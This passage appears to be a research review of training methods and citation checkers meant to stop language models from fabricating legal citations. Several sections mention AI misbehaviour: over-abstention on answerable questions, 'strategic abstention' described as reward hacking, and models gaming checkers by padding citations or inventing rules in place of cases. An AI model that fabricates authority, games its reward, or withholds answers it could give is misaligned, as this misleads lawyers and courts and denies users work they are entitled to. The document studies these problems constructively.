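| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. They also propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the same model can answer less readily for one user and more readily for another. Without a threshold in the prompt, a model has to use some default trade-off between errors and omissions, and no single model will suit everyone.

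### How sure a model should be for a court filing

The threshold depends on how much worse a false citation is than a missing one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) scores systems that choose legal authority, and counts each wrong citation as $k$ needless reviews. A review is needless if it sends a lawyer to check something although the right answer was available. If the model can only give one citation or abstain, this corresponds to a threshold of $t=k/(1+k)$. Demir tries values of 1, 5 and 10 for $k$, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.83 and 0.91. He calls these values illustrative because he knows of no empirical estimate of $k$ for legal research.

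The right threshold depends largely on whether anyone checks the citation. If a lookup takes ten minutes and a false citation that reaches the judge does as much harm as losing 50 hours of work, $k$ is 300 and the threshold is about 0.997. But if the lawyer looks up every citation anyway, a false one wastes only a few minutes, and a threshold near 0.5 is reasonable. Demir mentions proposals in California and Texas that would make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of the authorities they cite. Rules like these make a low threshold safer, but only if lawyers follow them, and the lawyers in *Mata* did not.

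Errors also add up over a brief. If a brief has ten citations, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.5% confidence in each, and a penalty of about 200. A model answering from memory seems unlikely to reach that level of confidence except for famous cases.

### Turning the rule into preference pairs

The earlier question about loss of society gives two useful pairs. In the first, the real *Zicherman* citation is chosen over "I'm not certain of the citation." In the second, that admission is chosen over the invented Eleventh Circuit version. The developer should use the first pair if the model always remembers the case and the second if it never does.

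Cases that the model only sometimes remembers are harder to handle. DPO learns from which of two answers is preferred, so a pair can't show that the penalty for a false citation should be three times the reward for a correct one, but the developer can add this by weighting the pairs. Suppose 40 of 100 sampled citations are right and the model can't tell which. The developer can make 40 pairs that favor citing over abstaining and 60 that favor abstaining over citing. With equal weights, training favors abstention whenever fewer than half of the citations are right, which is a threshold of 0.5. The three-to-one penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, so each of the 60 pairs needs a weight of 3.

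This requires a fair estimate of how often the model is right. With only ten samples, the estimate for a model that is right 75% of the time is typically off by about 14 percentage points. The estimates also go out of date as training changes what the model can recall.

In one *TruthRL* experiment, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule for the pairs. They sampled 256 answers to each question. If all were wrong, the chosen answer was "I don't know" and the rejected one was a random wrong answer. Otherwise they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. A question that the model answered correctly only once therefore counted as known, and its pair did not encourage the model to abstain. This rule would be too lenient for case citations.

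### TruthRL

A developer could also prompt a model to be cautious without training it. In Naboulsi's experiment, a prompt that invited uncertainty cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. Chen and colleagues found that a similar instruction in LegalCiteBench reduced some confident fabrication but did not make citations more accurate. Training might teach a model to be more selective about what it withholds.

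TruthRL is the clearest test of that idea, although it concerns general facts, not law. Wei and colleagues used GRPO with a three-valued reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with $t=0.5$. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same models with a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

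The third value matters because GRPO compares answers within a group. If one of four answers abstains and the other three are wrong, the two-valued reward gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores above the group's average, so training encourages it. If the group contains two correct answers, an abstention and a wrong answer, the abstention falls below the average and training discourages it.

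The researchers trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the average results without documents. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which the example answer is "I don't know" for any question that the model got wrong in all 256 samples.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
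| | SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| | GRPO, two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | GRPO, three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| | GRPO, two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | GRPO, three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-valued reward almost eliminated abstention, even though the prompt allowed "I don't know". With the three-valued reward, Llama's rate of wrong answers fell by about 33 percentage points from its level before training. Its rate of correct answers fell by only about one point, and Qwen's fell by four.

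These models would still be far too unreliable for a court, since about 40% of the answers they did give were wrong. That error rate is unsurprising with a threshold of 0.5, so a legal version would need a much higher threshold.

Another of their experiments hints at what a higher threshold does. On CRAG with documents supplied, Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 and to +0.5. With the other two values unchanged, these rewards correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75:

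| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. That measure gives correct and wrong answers equal weight. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, as it does at $t=0.75$, the model with the positive reward scores higher, at about 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the neutral one. The level of abstention they describe as excessive could be about right for a lawyer.

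### Preference pairs against reinforcement learning

Preference pairs have given less encouraging results. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on the pairs described above and tested it with documents. The average share of wrong answers fell only from 54.1% to 51.1%. Three more rounds of DPO with fresh pairs lowered it to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%. With GRPO and the three-valued reward, the share was 18.8%.

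They attribute the difference to GRPO's use of new answers that the model generates throughout training. This is plausible, but almost any question with one correct sample also counted as known in the pairs, so better labels might have narrowed the gap. Labels set before training did not help GRPO either. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions that the model had failed before training, wrong answers stayed at about 19% and correct ones fell from 44.4% to 42.1%.

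Reinforcement learning can get stuck if the model abstains every time, because every response in a group then earns the same reward of 0 and the reward no longer pushes the model to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse, in which the KL penalty can also stop pulling the model back, and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

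A checker that rejects correct answers can also make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on nearly everything. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but their figures imply that almost none were correct. This is probably because the program rejected correct answers that were worded differently, which made answering look riskier than it was. The same could happen with citations. Suppose the checker's database contains 90% of real cases, the threshold is 0.95, and the model can't tell which cases are missing. Then even a model that knew every citation would do best by always abstaining.

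### Rewards for stated confidence

If users need different thresholds, a developer could train on all of them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with the prompt by Kalai and colleagues, drawing a random threshold $t$ for each training question. The model gave fewer false answers as training went on, but it didn't become more selective when the prompt asked for more confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes another training method and reports fine-grained control over the target. Because a model may only be reacting to cautious wording, a convincing test needs a control like the one in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), in which the threshold in the prompt varies but the reward always uses 0.75.

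Another solution is to have the model always write the citation along with its confidence $c$, and let a separate program hide citations whose confidence is below the user's threshold. Wei and colleagues describe a method of this kind called RLCR, which gives a correct answer a reward of $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. The penalty for a false citation is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right, so overstating confidence lowers the expected reward.

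This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. A model with confidence $c$ should answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at every threshold above it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) adds up the scores over all thresholds, giving each a weight $w(t)$:

$$\text{correct: }\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad \text{wrong: }-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

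With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, these integrals give exactly the RLCR reward. This weight shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 1, so RLCR gives little weight to the difference between 95% and 99% confidence, which is what matters in a court filing. A legal version should put more weight on high thresholds.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals more directly with excessive caution. Its method first finds the confidence cutoff that lets the model answer as many questions as possible at a chosen error rate. It then rewards confidence scores that put correct answers above the cutoff and wrong ones below it, so a model can't do well by giving every answer low confidence.

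### Whether confidence tracks the truth

All these methods need some signal that separates the model's good citations from its bad ones. Suppose a model's best guess is right on 40 of 100 questions, with $t=0.75$. If the model assigns every guess the same confidence, it should abstain on all 100, which earns 0 points. A model that remembers the same cases but can perfectly separate the 40 right guesses from the 60 wrong ones cites 40 real cases and earns 40 points.

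Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterward. For citations, the best sign of a usable signal is Naboulsi's probe, which could often tell real citations from fabricated ones using the internal states of one small model.

Demir's experiment tests this on American case law, though with multiple-choice questions instead of free writing. Each question shows a passage from an opinion that cites a case, and the model has to pick the holding the case was cited for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one, so that "none of these" became the right answer. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions.

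He also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text. The company behind the most cautious one, Jev, says it used reinforcement learning to train the model to make these probabilities match outcomes. Jev picked a false holding in 30% of the altered questions, but it abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with under 8% for every ordinary model. It made about 130 fewer false picks than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious ordinary model, but at least 660 more needless abstentions. On these two errors alone, Jev is the better choice only if a false citation does more than about five times as much harm as a needless review.

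Combining models worked better. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but required more reviews. Demir also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, and it learned to answer and abstain much as Jev does. So training can teach a small model to reject unsuitable authority when it is given the options. Withholding a citation from memory is harder, because the model has to judge its own recall without a list to check it against.

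### Refusing too much

The most obvious drawback is that the model stops answering questions it could answer. When Wei and colleagues tested their R-Tuning model on grade-school math problems, it abstained on 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This suggests that training a model to imitate "I don't know" makes abstaining a habit, and that also rewarding correct answers limits it. A poorly designed citation reward carries the same risk, and *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes strategic abstention as a form of reward hacking in legal models.

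Lawyers also have a duty to find authority. A court won't accept "I'm not certain" in place of a precedent, and American professional rules require lawyers to disclose controlling decisions that go directly against their client if the other side hasn't disclosed them. Missing a decision can lose a case, yet the threshold rule gives the model a score of 0 for it.

Developers could respond by charging for abstention. If a wrong citation costs $\lambda$ and an abstention costs $m$, citing pays when

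$$p>\frac{\lambda-m}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=3$ and an abstention penalty of $m=0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.625. The penalty makes the model guess more readily without helping it find anything. In the CRAG experiment, a half-point penalty for abstention raised correct answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5 points.

Rewarding each correct citation separately is a better reply. A model then earns less for one safe citation than for three correct ones, and each doubtful citation must still clear the threshold. The checker must also test relevance to keep the model from padding its answers with irrelevant citations.

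An abstention can also lead to a search instead of ending the task. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific passage should cite. The model searches an index of papers and must choose one that it has retrieved, so it can't invent a reference. But its reward has only two values, which gives it no reason to report that none of the retrieved papers fits. Adding a neutral reward for that report would encourage the model to abstain when its search fails, rather than cite a real paper that doesn't fit.

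### Stating the rule without a case

A model that can't recall a citation may still know the law. If a lawyer asked about loss of society, it could explain that the Warsaw Convention leaves the question to domestic law and suggest looking for a Supreme Court decision from the 1990s. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" leaves out such responses.

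*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) provides evidence that a model can leave out a statute citation and still answer correctly. Liao gave four models 118 civil-law questions from Taiwan's bar examination, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention citations. He then added a sentence saying that a model unsure of the exact article number could reason without naming one. For three models, the share of answers that named an article fell from 71–90% to about 5%, and accuracy changed by less than one point. For the fourth, Qwen3.6 Flash, the share fell from 96% to 57%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

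Liao's figures imply that Qwen originally named the governing article in about 53% of its answers, and the other three models in only 8% to 11%. Qwen also kept the most citations, so the sentence may have made models somewhat selective. But the other three must have dropped some correct citations too, since they had originally named the right article more often than they later named any article at all. The questions were also multiple-choice, which makes it easier to reach the right answer without the statute.

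If the reward depends only on citations, a partial answer that misstates the law without citing a case earns the same 0 as an honest abstention, so the model could stop inventing cases but continue inventing rules. Preventing that requires a checker that can judge the statement of law. Even with a correct partial answer, a lawyer would still have to find the missing case, although the description of the rule should make that search much shorter.

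## Whether citations can be checked reliably during training

Verified preference pairs, citation rewards and penalties for false citations all need a checker that can determine, thousands of times and usually without a lawyer, whether a citation is real. This is hard for American case law because no free public database contains every decision. When the checker can't find a case, the case may be fabricated or just missing from the database. If the checker misclassifies the case, the model trains on a false label.

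### One citation through a checker

Suppose a model supports a statement about grand juries with "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", an example from Liu and colleagues. A full check has five steps:

1. **Extract.** A program finds the citation in the answer and splits it into the party names, the reporter citation (995 F.2d 348), the court, the year and the pincite, which is the page or pages relied on (352–53).
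2. **Normalize.** It rewrites variants such as "995 F. 2d 348" in one standard form. It also needs a list of parallel citations, because the same decision can appear in several reporters. *Zicherman*, for example, is at both 516 U.S. 217 and 116 S. Ct. 629.
3. **Look up.** It searches a database for volume 995, page 348, and finds a decision. A checker that stopped here would pass the citation.
4. **Compare names.** The decision on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so the citation is fabricated.
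5. **Test support.** If the names had matched, the checker would still have to open the decision and see whether pages 352–53 support the statement.

The first four steps make up the existence check and the last is the support check.

A checker can make errors before the lookup, while extracting citations from the text. Ovcharov's extractor for Ukrainian law recognizes articles of the constitution and sixteen legal codes but not of other named laws, so an invented article of any other law never counts against a model. CourtListener's lookup tool recognizes reporter citations but not pincites, so Liu and colleagues had to write their own program to find pincites.

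A checker that compares case names must allow for small errors. The same researchers found more than ten typing errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. A strict comparison would label that citation fabricated, while a very loose one would accept a different case with a similar name. Another brief cited 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. A checker can detect that the name and number don't match, but it can't determine whether someone mistyped a digit or made the number up.

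### Where a checker can look up American cases

CourtListener is the obvious place to start because it is free and has a lookup tool that programs can use. Liu and colleagues ran the tool on 27,949 distinct citations from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. It failed to find 2,854 of them (about 10%), most of which were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Nearly all of the missing citations are probably real, since lawyers wrote the briefs before chatbots were in common use.

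Coverage could be lower for the cases that a model cites, because less-cited cases are more likely to be missing from free collections. In the same study, half of the cases cited by the GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 later citations, but the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. State courts are a particular problem because CourtListener has only some of their unreported decisions. Naboulsi left state courts out of his questions because a case he had invented might have matched a real one that he couldn't see.

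A decision in the database may still lack the information needed to check whether it supports a claim. The page numbers of printed reporters come from commercial publishers, and free copies often omit them. Of the opinions that Liu and colleagues' checking programs retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so checking a citation against it won't reveal that the decision has been vacated.

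The Caselaw Access Project fills some of these gaps. Harvard's law library scanned bound volumes for it, so its texts keep the printed page numbers, but it lacks decisions that were never printed. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page. Westlaw and LexisNexis are the most complete, but commercial providers can bill up to $100 for a single query. Even on Westlaw, Liu and colleagues failed to find a few citations from real briefs. They were not confident that the cases didn't exist, so they marked those citations as optional answers in their test.

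Reinforcement learning also requires many lookups. If a model writes ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts and each answer has five citations, one pass through the prompts requires 50,000 lookups, or about 14 hours at one lookup per second. A developer would therefore want a local copy of the data, such as the COLD Cases dataset that Harvard's Library Innovation Lab publishes with the organization behind CourtListener. A local copy also stays the same throughout training, but it leaves out decisions issued after the download.

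These gaps are partly an American problem. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". A developer could therefore rely on an existence check much more when training a model on recent Canadian case law than on American case law.

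### The same answers against two databases

Ovcharov measured how much a checker's coverage can distort its results, for statutes rather than cases. He asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and extracted the statute articles cited in their 400 answers. He counted an article as real if at least one of the court decisions used to build a citation graph had cited it.

He checked the same answers against two versions of the graph. The sparse one, from May 2026, had about 467,000 citation records from some 33,000 decisions. The dense one, built ten weeks later from the same national registry, had 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The table gives the average share of an answer's citations that each graph contained:

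| Model | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 99.7% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 82.2% | 99.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 79.1% | 98.9% |

With the sparse graph, 15% to 21% of the citations appear to be hallucinated. With the dense graph, 0.1% to 1.1% do, and a different model ranks first.

The results from the sparse graph looked plausible. Ovcharov points out that they were close to the well-known range of 17% to 33% for American legal research tools, which seemed to confirm them. They also varied between areas of law in ways that a lawyer could explain. For instance, Nova Pro scored only 46% on family law, and a plausible explanation was that few family disputes reach the higher courts. But the sparse graph contained few citations to the Family Code, and with the dense graph Nova Pro scored 100%.

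The two graphs also differ in the kinds of law they include, so he isolated the effect of coverage by deleting records from the dense graph at random. If each record survives with probability $p$, an article that courts cited $k$ times stays in the graph with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

since it disappears only if all $k$ records do. In this test, a graph the size of the sparse one keeps about 0.16% of the records. The formula then gives these chances that a real article is still in the graph:

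| Times courts cited the article | 0.16% of records kept | 3.2% kept | 17.8% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 28% | 86% |
| 100 | 15% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Rarely cited articles disappear first when the graph is thinned, so at the sparse graph's size the check mostly measures how often courts cite an article. Using only the number of times courts had cited each article, the thinned graph reproduced the four models' sparse scores with an average error of 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale. All four models' scores came within 0.05 of their final values at 9.6 million records, about twenty times the size of the sparse graph, and within 0.02 at 54 million. Real collections grow court by court or year by year, not at random, so these thresholds are approximate even for Ukraine.

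The sparse graph was the less accurate of the two. Ovcharov checked 54 citations it had rejected against an independent registry of legislation, and all 54 were real provisions. They came from a fifth system, LEX Chat, which he excluded from the comparison because it searches the same court decisions that the graph is built from. The 54 citations show that the sparse graph's rejections were unreliable, but they are not a sample from the 400 answers.

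The dense graph rejected only four distinct articles. Two were invented, and one was real but had never been cited in the collection. The fourth, article 261 of the Labor Code, falls within the code's range of numbers but appears in no edition in the registry. It may have been repealed, but Ovcharov could not tell. An existence check gives outdated and invented citations the same label, although they call for different corrections.

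He also resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times to test whether the scores could rank the models. For all six pairs of models, at every size of graph, the difference in scores was no larger than chance would explain. The models may still differ in accuracy, and a test with more questions might show it.

A developer needs correct labels on individual citations more than a ranking of models, and the dense graph's labels seem good. But when 99% of citations pass, most groups of answers in GRPO would contain no failures, and the existence reward would give no training signal from those groups. This would be less of a problem for case citations that models produce from memory, because they get those wrong far more often.

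Ovcharov expects gaps in coverage to do more damage in case law, where collections are patchier, but he hasn't tested this. There is good reason to agree with him, because no list of American case law is both complete and free. A legal code is a finite list, so a developer can avoid the problem there by checking citations against the legislation itself.

A citation graph for case law that counts a case as real whenever a decision cites it would also include some fabricated cases. For example, it would include "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", because Judge Castel's order in *Mata* cites that case to call it fake. Many of the rulings in Charlotin's database probably quote fabricated cases too. The graph would have to exclude these rulings, or accept only cases whose own text is in the collection.

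### A checker that can return "unverifiable"

To label 40,840 citations for his study of fabrication, Naboulsi used a language model to extract them and a program to look them up in CourtListener and four indexes of academic and medical work. The academic indexes don't cover case law, so failing to find a case there isn't evidence that the case was fabricated. He therefore labeled legal citations with no match in CourtListener as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Otherwise, many of the obscure federal decisions in his questions would have counted as fabricated.

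Across all three domains, the database stage labeled 21.7% of citations real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. These labels were poor, agreeing with the researcher's own labels on only 46% of a blind sample of 50 citations from a pilot study. In law, the rule would also have excluded 64% to 91% of the answers with citations from the analysis, because it labeled every citation in them unverifiable.

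He then added a judge, a language model that could search the web, to review the citations that the databases had not confirmed. Agreement on the 50 citations rose to 96%, and the share of excluded legal answers fell to between 2% and 5%. However, always answering "real" would have scored 88% on that sample, because 88% of its citations were real. On a harder sample of 150 citations from the main study, the whole pipeline's weighted accuracy was 72%, against 55% for always answering "real". The pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it labeled fabricated were actually fabricated.

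The pipeline's worst errors came from the databases. Of 45 citations that the judge labeled real, overruling the databases, 43 were real. But of 20 citations accepted as real because of a database match, without going to the judge, only 12 were. Naboulsi sent 6,852 of the citations accepted this way to the judge, which labeled 26.8% of them fabricated. A database match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the program doesn't compare every part of the citation.

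The judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated as the work went on. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of questions and models was almost the same. It also searched less during the second stretch. Its searching later recovered, but the share it called fabricated stayed at about 50%. When Naboulsi had it judge 500 of the same citations again from identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed after weighting. He found no clear sign that the drift had distorted his comparisons between prompts. Drift would be harder to contain in reinforcement learning, because the model would be trained on a reward whose meaning had changed partway through.

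The judge was weak on case law because it had no access to CourtListener. The judge settled nearly half of the legal citations after one search and labeled 90% of those real. One search can confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming the volume and page, so the pipeline may have missed citations that pair a real case name with false numbers. He describes this as an unresolved limitation. A training reward with the same weakness would teach a model to get case names right but not volume and page numbers.

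### How well models find errors in briefs

Liu and colleagues built a test for citation checkers. It has 1,300 entries, of which 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeals briefs and 300 are descriptions, written by language models, of a case's holding. The researchers put errors of five types into half of the excerpts. The entries contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error.

They gave several models access to CourtListener and a web search, and asked them to find the errors in 390 held-out entries. The table shows the share of each error type that three of the systems found. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, here running Opus 4.8.

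| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Invented a reporter, volume and page | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or number of another real case | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | Gave an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
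| Misrepresented content | Changed the holding, or used a model's false account of it | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The perfect scores on nonexistent citations are partly due to how the researchers made them. A model can reject "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", for example, without any lookup, because the *California Reporter* has no fourth series. The fabricated citations in *Mata*, by contrast, had real reporters and plausible volumes. The wrong names are a more realistic test, and the better systems did well on those too.

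Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error to detect, but their figures support this for only one of the six systems they tested. The other five did worst on pincites. Checkers probably miss these two errors for different reasons. A checker that misses a wrong pincite often lacks the page numbers, which better data would fix, but a checker may miss a misstated holding even when it has the whole opinion. Misrepresentation also matters more, because it can mislead a court about the law.

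A citation checker needs to catch errors without flagging passages that have none. GPT-5 found 84.4% of all errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code found only 62.8% of errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one, and it had the best F1 score, 68.8%. Newer models may do better, but a reward built on any of these systems would penalize many good citations.

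Gaps in the database caused some of the false alarms. The held-out entries include 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup doesn't find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25%. It confirmed 40 of the others in other ways, for example by finding an opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

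Checking citations this carefully took GPT-5 an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, though a typical excerpt has only two citations, and it reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts. Checking 10,000 sampled answers of that length would take about 150,000 steps. This is more practical for a fixed set of preference pairs than for reinforcement learning, where every update requires new answers.

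### What checker errors do to training labels

Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations, 300 of them fabricated. A checker catches 95% of the fabricated ones, but it also rejects the 20% of real ones that are missing from its database. It therefore rejects 285 fabricated citations and 140 real ones, so 33% of its rejections are wrong. Of the 575 citations it accepts, only 15, or about 3%, are fabricated.

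If a developer pairs accepted citations with rejected ones at random, about 65% of the preference pairs will have a real citation chosen and a fabricated one rejected. In another 32%, both citations are real. Fewer than 1% have the labels reversed. The pairs with two real citations are harmful because the rejected case is always one that the database lacks, so they teach the model to avoid obscure and unreported decisions.

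GRPO amplifies the error of penalizing real citations that are missing from the database. If four answers to a prompt each cite a different real case and the database lacks one of them, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The answer with the missing case gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. If every citation has to pass, answers with more citations are more likely to be wrongly penalized. When the database covers 80% of real cases, an answer with five real citations has only a 33% chance of full reward, assuming that the gaps are independent.

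Labels also get worse as the model gets better. Liu and colleagues' test of eight ChatGPT models gives realistic fabrication rates. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest they tested. The table gives the share of rejected citations that are really good ones, for a checker that catches 95% of fabrications:

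| Fabricated, out of 1,000 | 80% coverage | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33% | 20% | 2% |
| 66 (as with GPT-5.1) | 75% | 60% | 13% |
| 12 (as with mid-2024 GPT-4o) | 95% | 90% | 46% |

CourtListener covered roughly 90% of the citations in lawyers' briefs. At that coverage, most of the citations a checker rejected from a model like GPT-5.1 would be real. A checker that is useful at the start of training can therefore do harm near the end, when the model fabricates few citations.

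A third label, "unknown", removes much of this error. The checker then needs positive evidence before it calls a citation false. For example, Varghese's supposed first page falls in the middle of another decision. An invented Westlaw number that matches nothing is only unknown. Suppose that 200 of the 285 rejected fabrications conflict with something in the database in this way, that the other 85 merely have no match, and that no real citation causes a conflict:

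| Label | Real citations | Fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 560 | 15 |
| False | 0 | 200 |
| Unknown | 140 | 85 |

The "false" label is now always right, up from 67% of the time, but 225 citations have no usable label. With DPO, the developer can leave these citations out of the pairs. With GRPO, the developer can remove any answer with an unlabeled citation from its group. In the example with four real cases, the remaining rewards are 1, 1 and 1, so all the advantages are zero and the model isn't pushed away from a good citation.

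Dropping these citations also means the model gets the least training where its memory is weakest, because most of them refer to obscure or unreported decisions. Counting them as real would be worse, because 100 of the 800 accepted citations would then be fabricated. The developer could instead pay a lawyer to look them up. At ten minutes each, all 225 citations would take nearly 38 hours, which is reasonable for a test set but not for a training run that produces thousands of new citations an hour.

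### Model judges

Developers often give the support check to a language model. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, used one as part of the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. After SFT, they trained it using GRPO with three rewards:

- 1 point for the correct answer, with a weight of 0.9
- 1 point for the required format, with a weight of 0.1
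- 0, 1 or 2 points from a model judge for legal validity, with a weight of 0.1

The judge compares the model's reasoning with the standard answer. It is also instructed to look for a proper legal argument from a rule and the facts to a conclusion, and for citations that follow formal standards. A correct, well-formatted answer scores 1.0 with worthless reasoning and 1.2 with perfect reasoning. A wrong answer with perfect reasoning scores 0.3, so good reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

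The low weight offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. On questions that the model already answers correctly, the judge's scores therefore determine what it learns. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and well formatted, and the judge gives 2 points to one and 0 to the others. The rewards are 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the others, the same as if the rewards had been 1, 0, 0 and 0.

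This kind of judge can assess whether an argument is coherent and agrees with a standard answer, which no database can do. But the standard answer is its only outside evidence. If the model cites an invented article in perfect format to support the right conclusion, the judge can catch the invention only if the standard answer or its own memory contradicts it. Hou and colleagues' results with model raters suggest that the judge would often miss it. The method also needs a standard answer for every question, and an open request for authority doesn't have one.

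A judge that can read the cited opinion is better able to tell whether it supports the claim. GPT-5's results on misrepresented content show that such a judge can catch most errors, but its false alarms mean that a developer can't assume its rejections are correct. People also make mistakes, but they are much more consistent. When a second expert reviewed 40 of Liu and colleagues' labels for misrepresented content, the two experts agreed on 95% and considered the rest borderline. A developer could therefore have lawyers label a sample, measure how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a citation, and use only the verdicts that prove reliable.

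### Law written in a formal language

Another proposal would replace the judge's opinion with proof. Lawyers and programmers would translate a law into a formal language, and a program would verify whether a conclusion follows from the rules and the stated facts. People can already write some statutes this way, for example in Catala, a programming language that researchers at the French institute Inria designed for tax and benefits law.

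The time limit in *Mata* is a good example. Under article 35 of the Montreal Convention, passengers lose the right to damages if they do not sue within two years of arrival. This can be written as a formal rule that bars a claim if the filing date is later than the arrival date plus two years. Suppose a model writes that a passenger who landed on 1 March 2022 and sued on 1 April 2024 is too late under article 35. A program can confirm that the article exists, that it contains the rule and that the conclusion follows. If the model cites article 53 instead, the proof fails. The program gives the same verdict every time, so this reward would not drift as Naboulsi's judge did.

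The proof is reliable only if the programmer translated the rule correctly. If the programmer wrongly counts the two years from the date of the accident, the program will consistently approve wrong answers. The program also takes the facts as given, although lawyers often dispute them. And many legal rules depend on words such as "reasonable", which someone has to interpret before a program can apply them.

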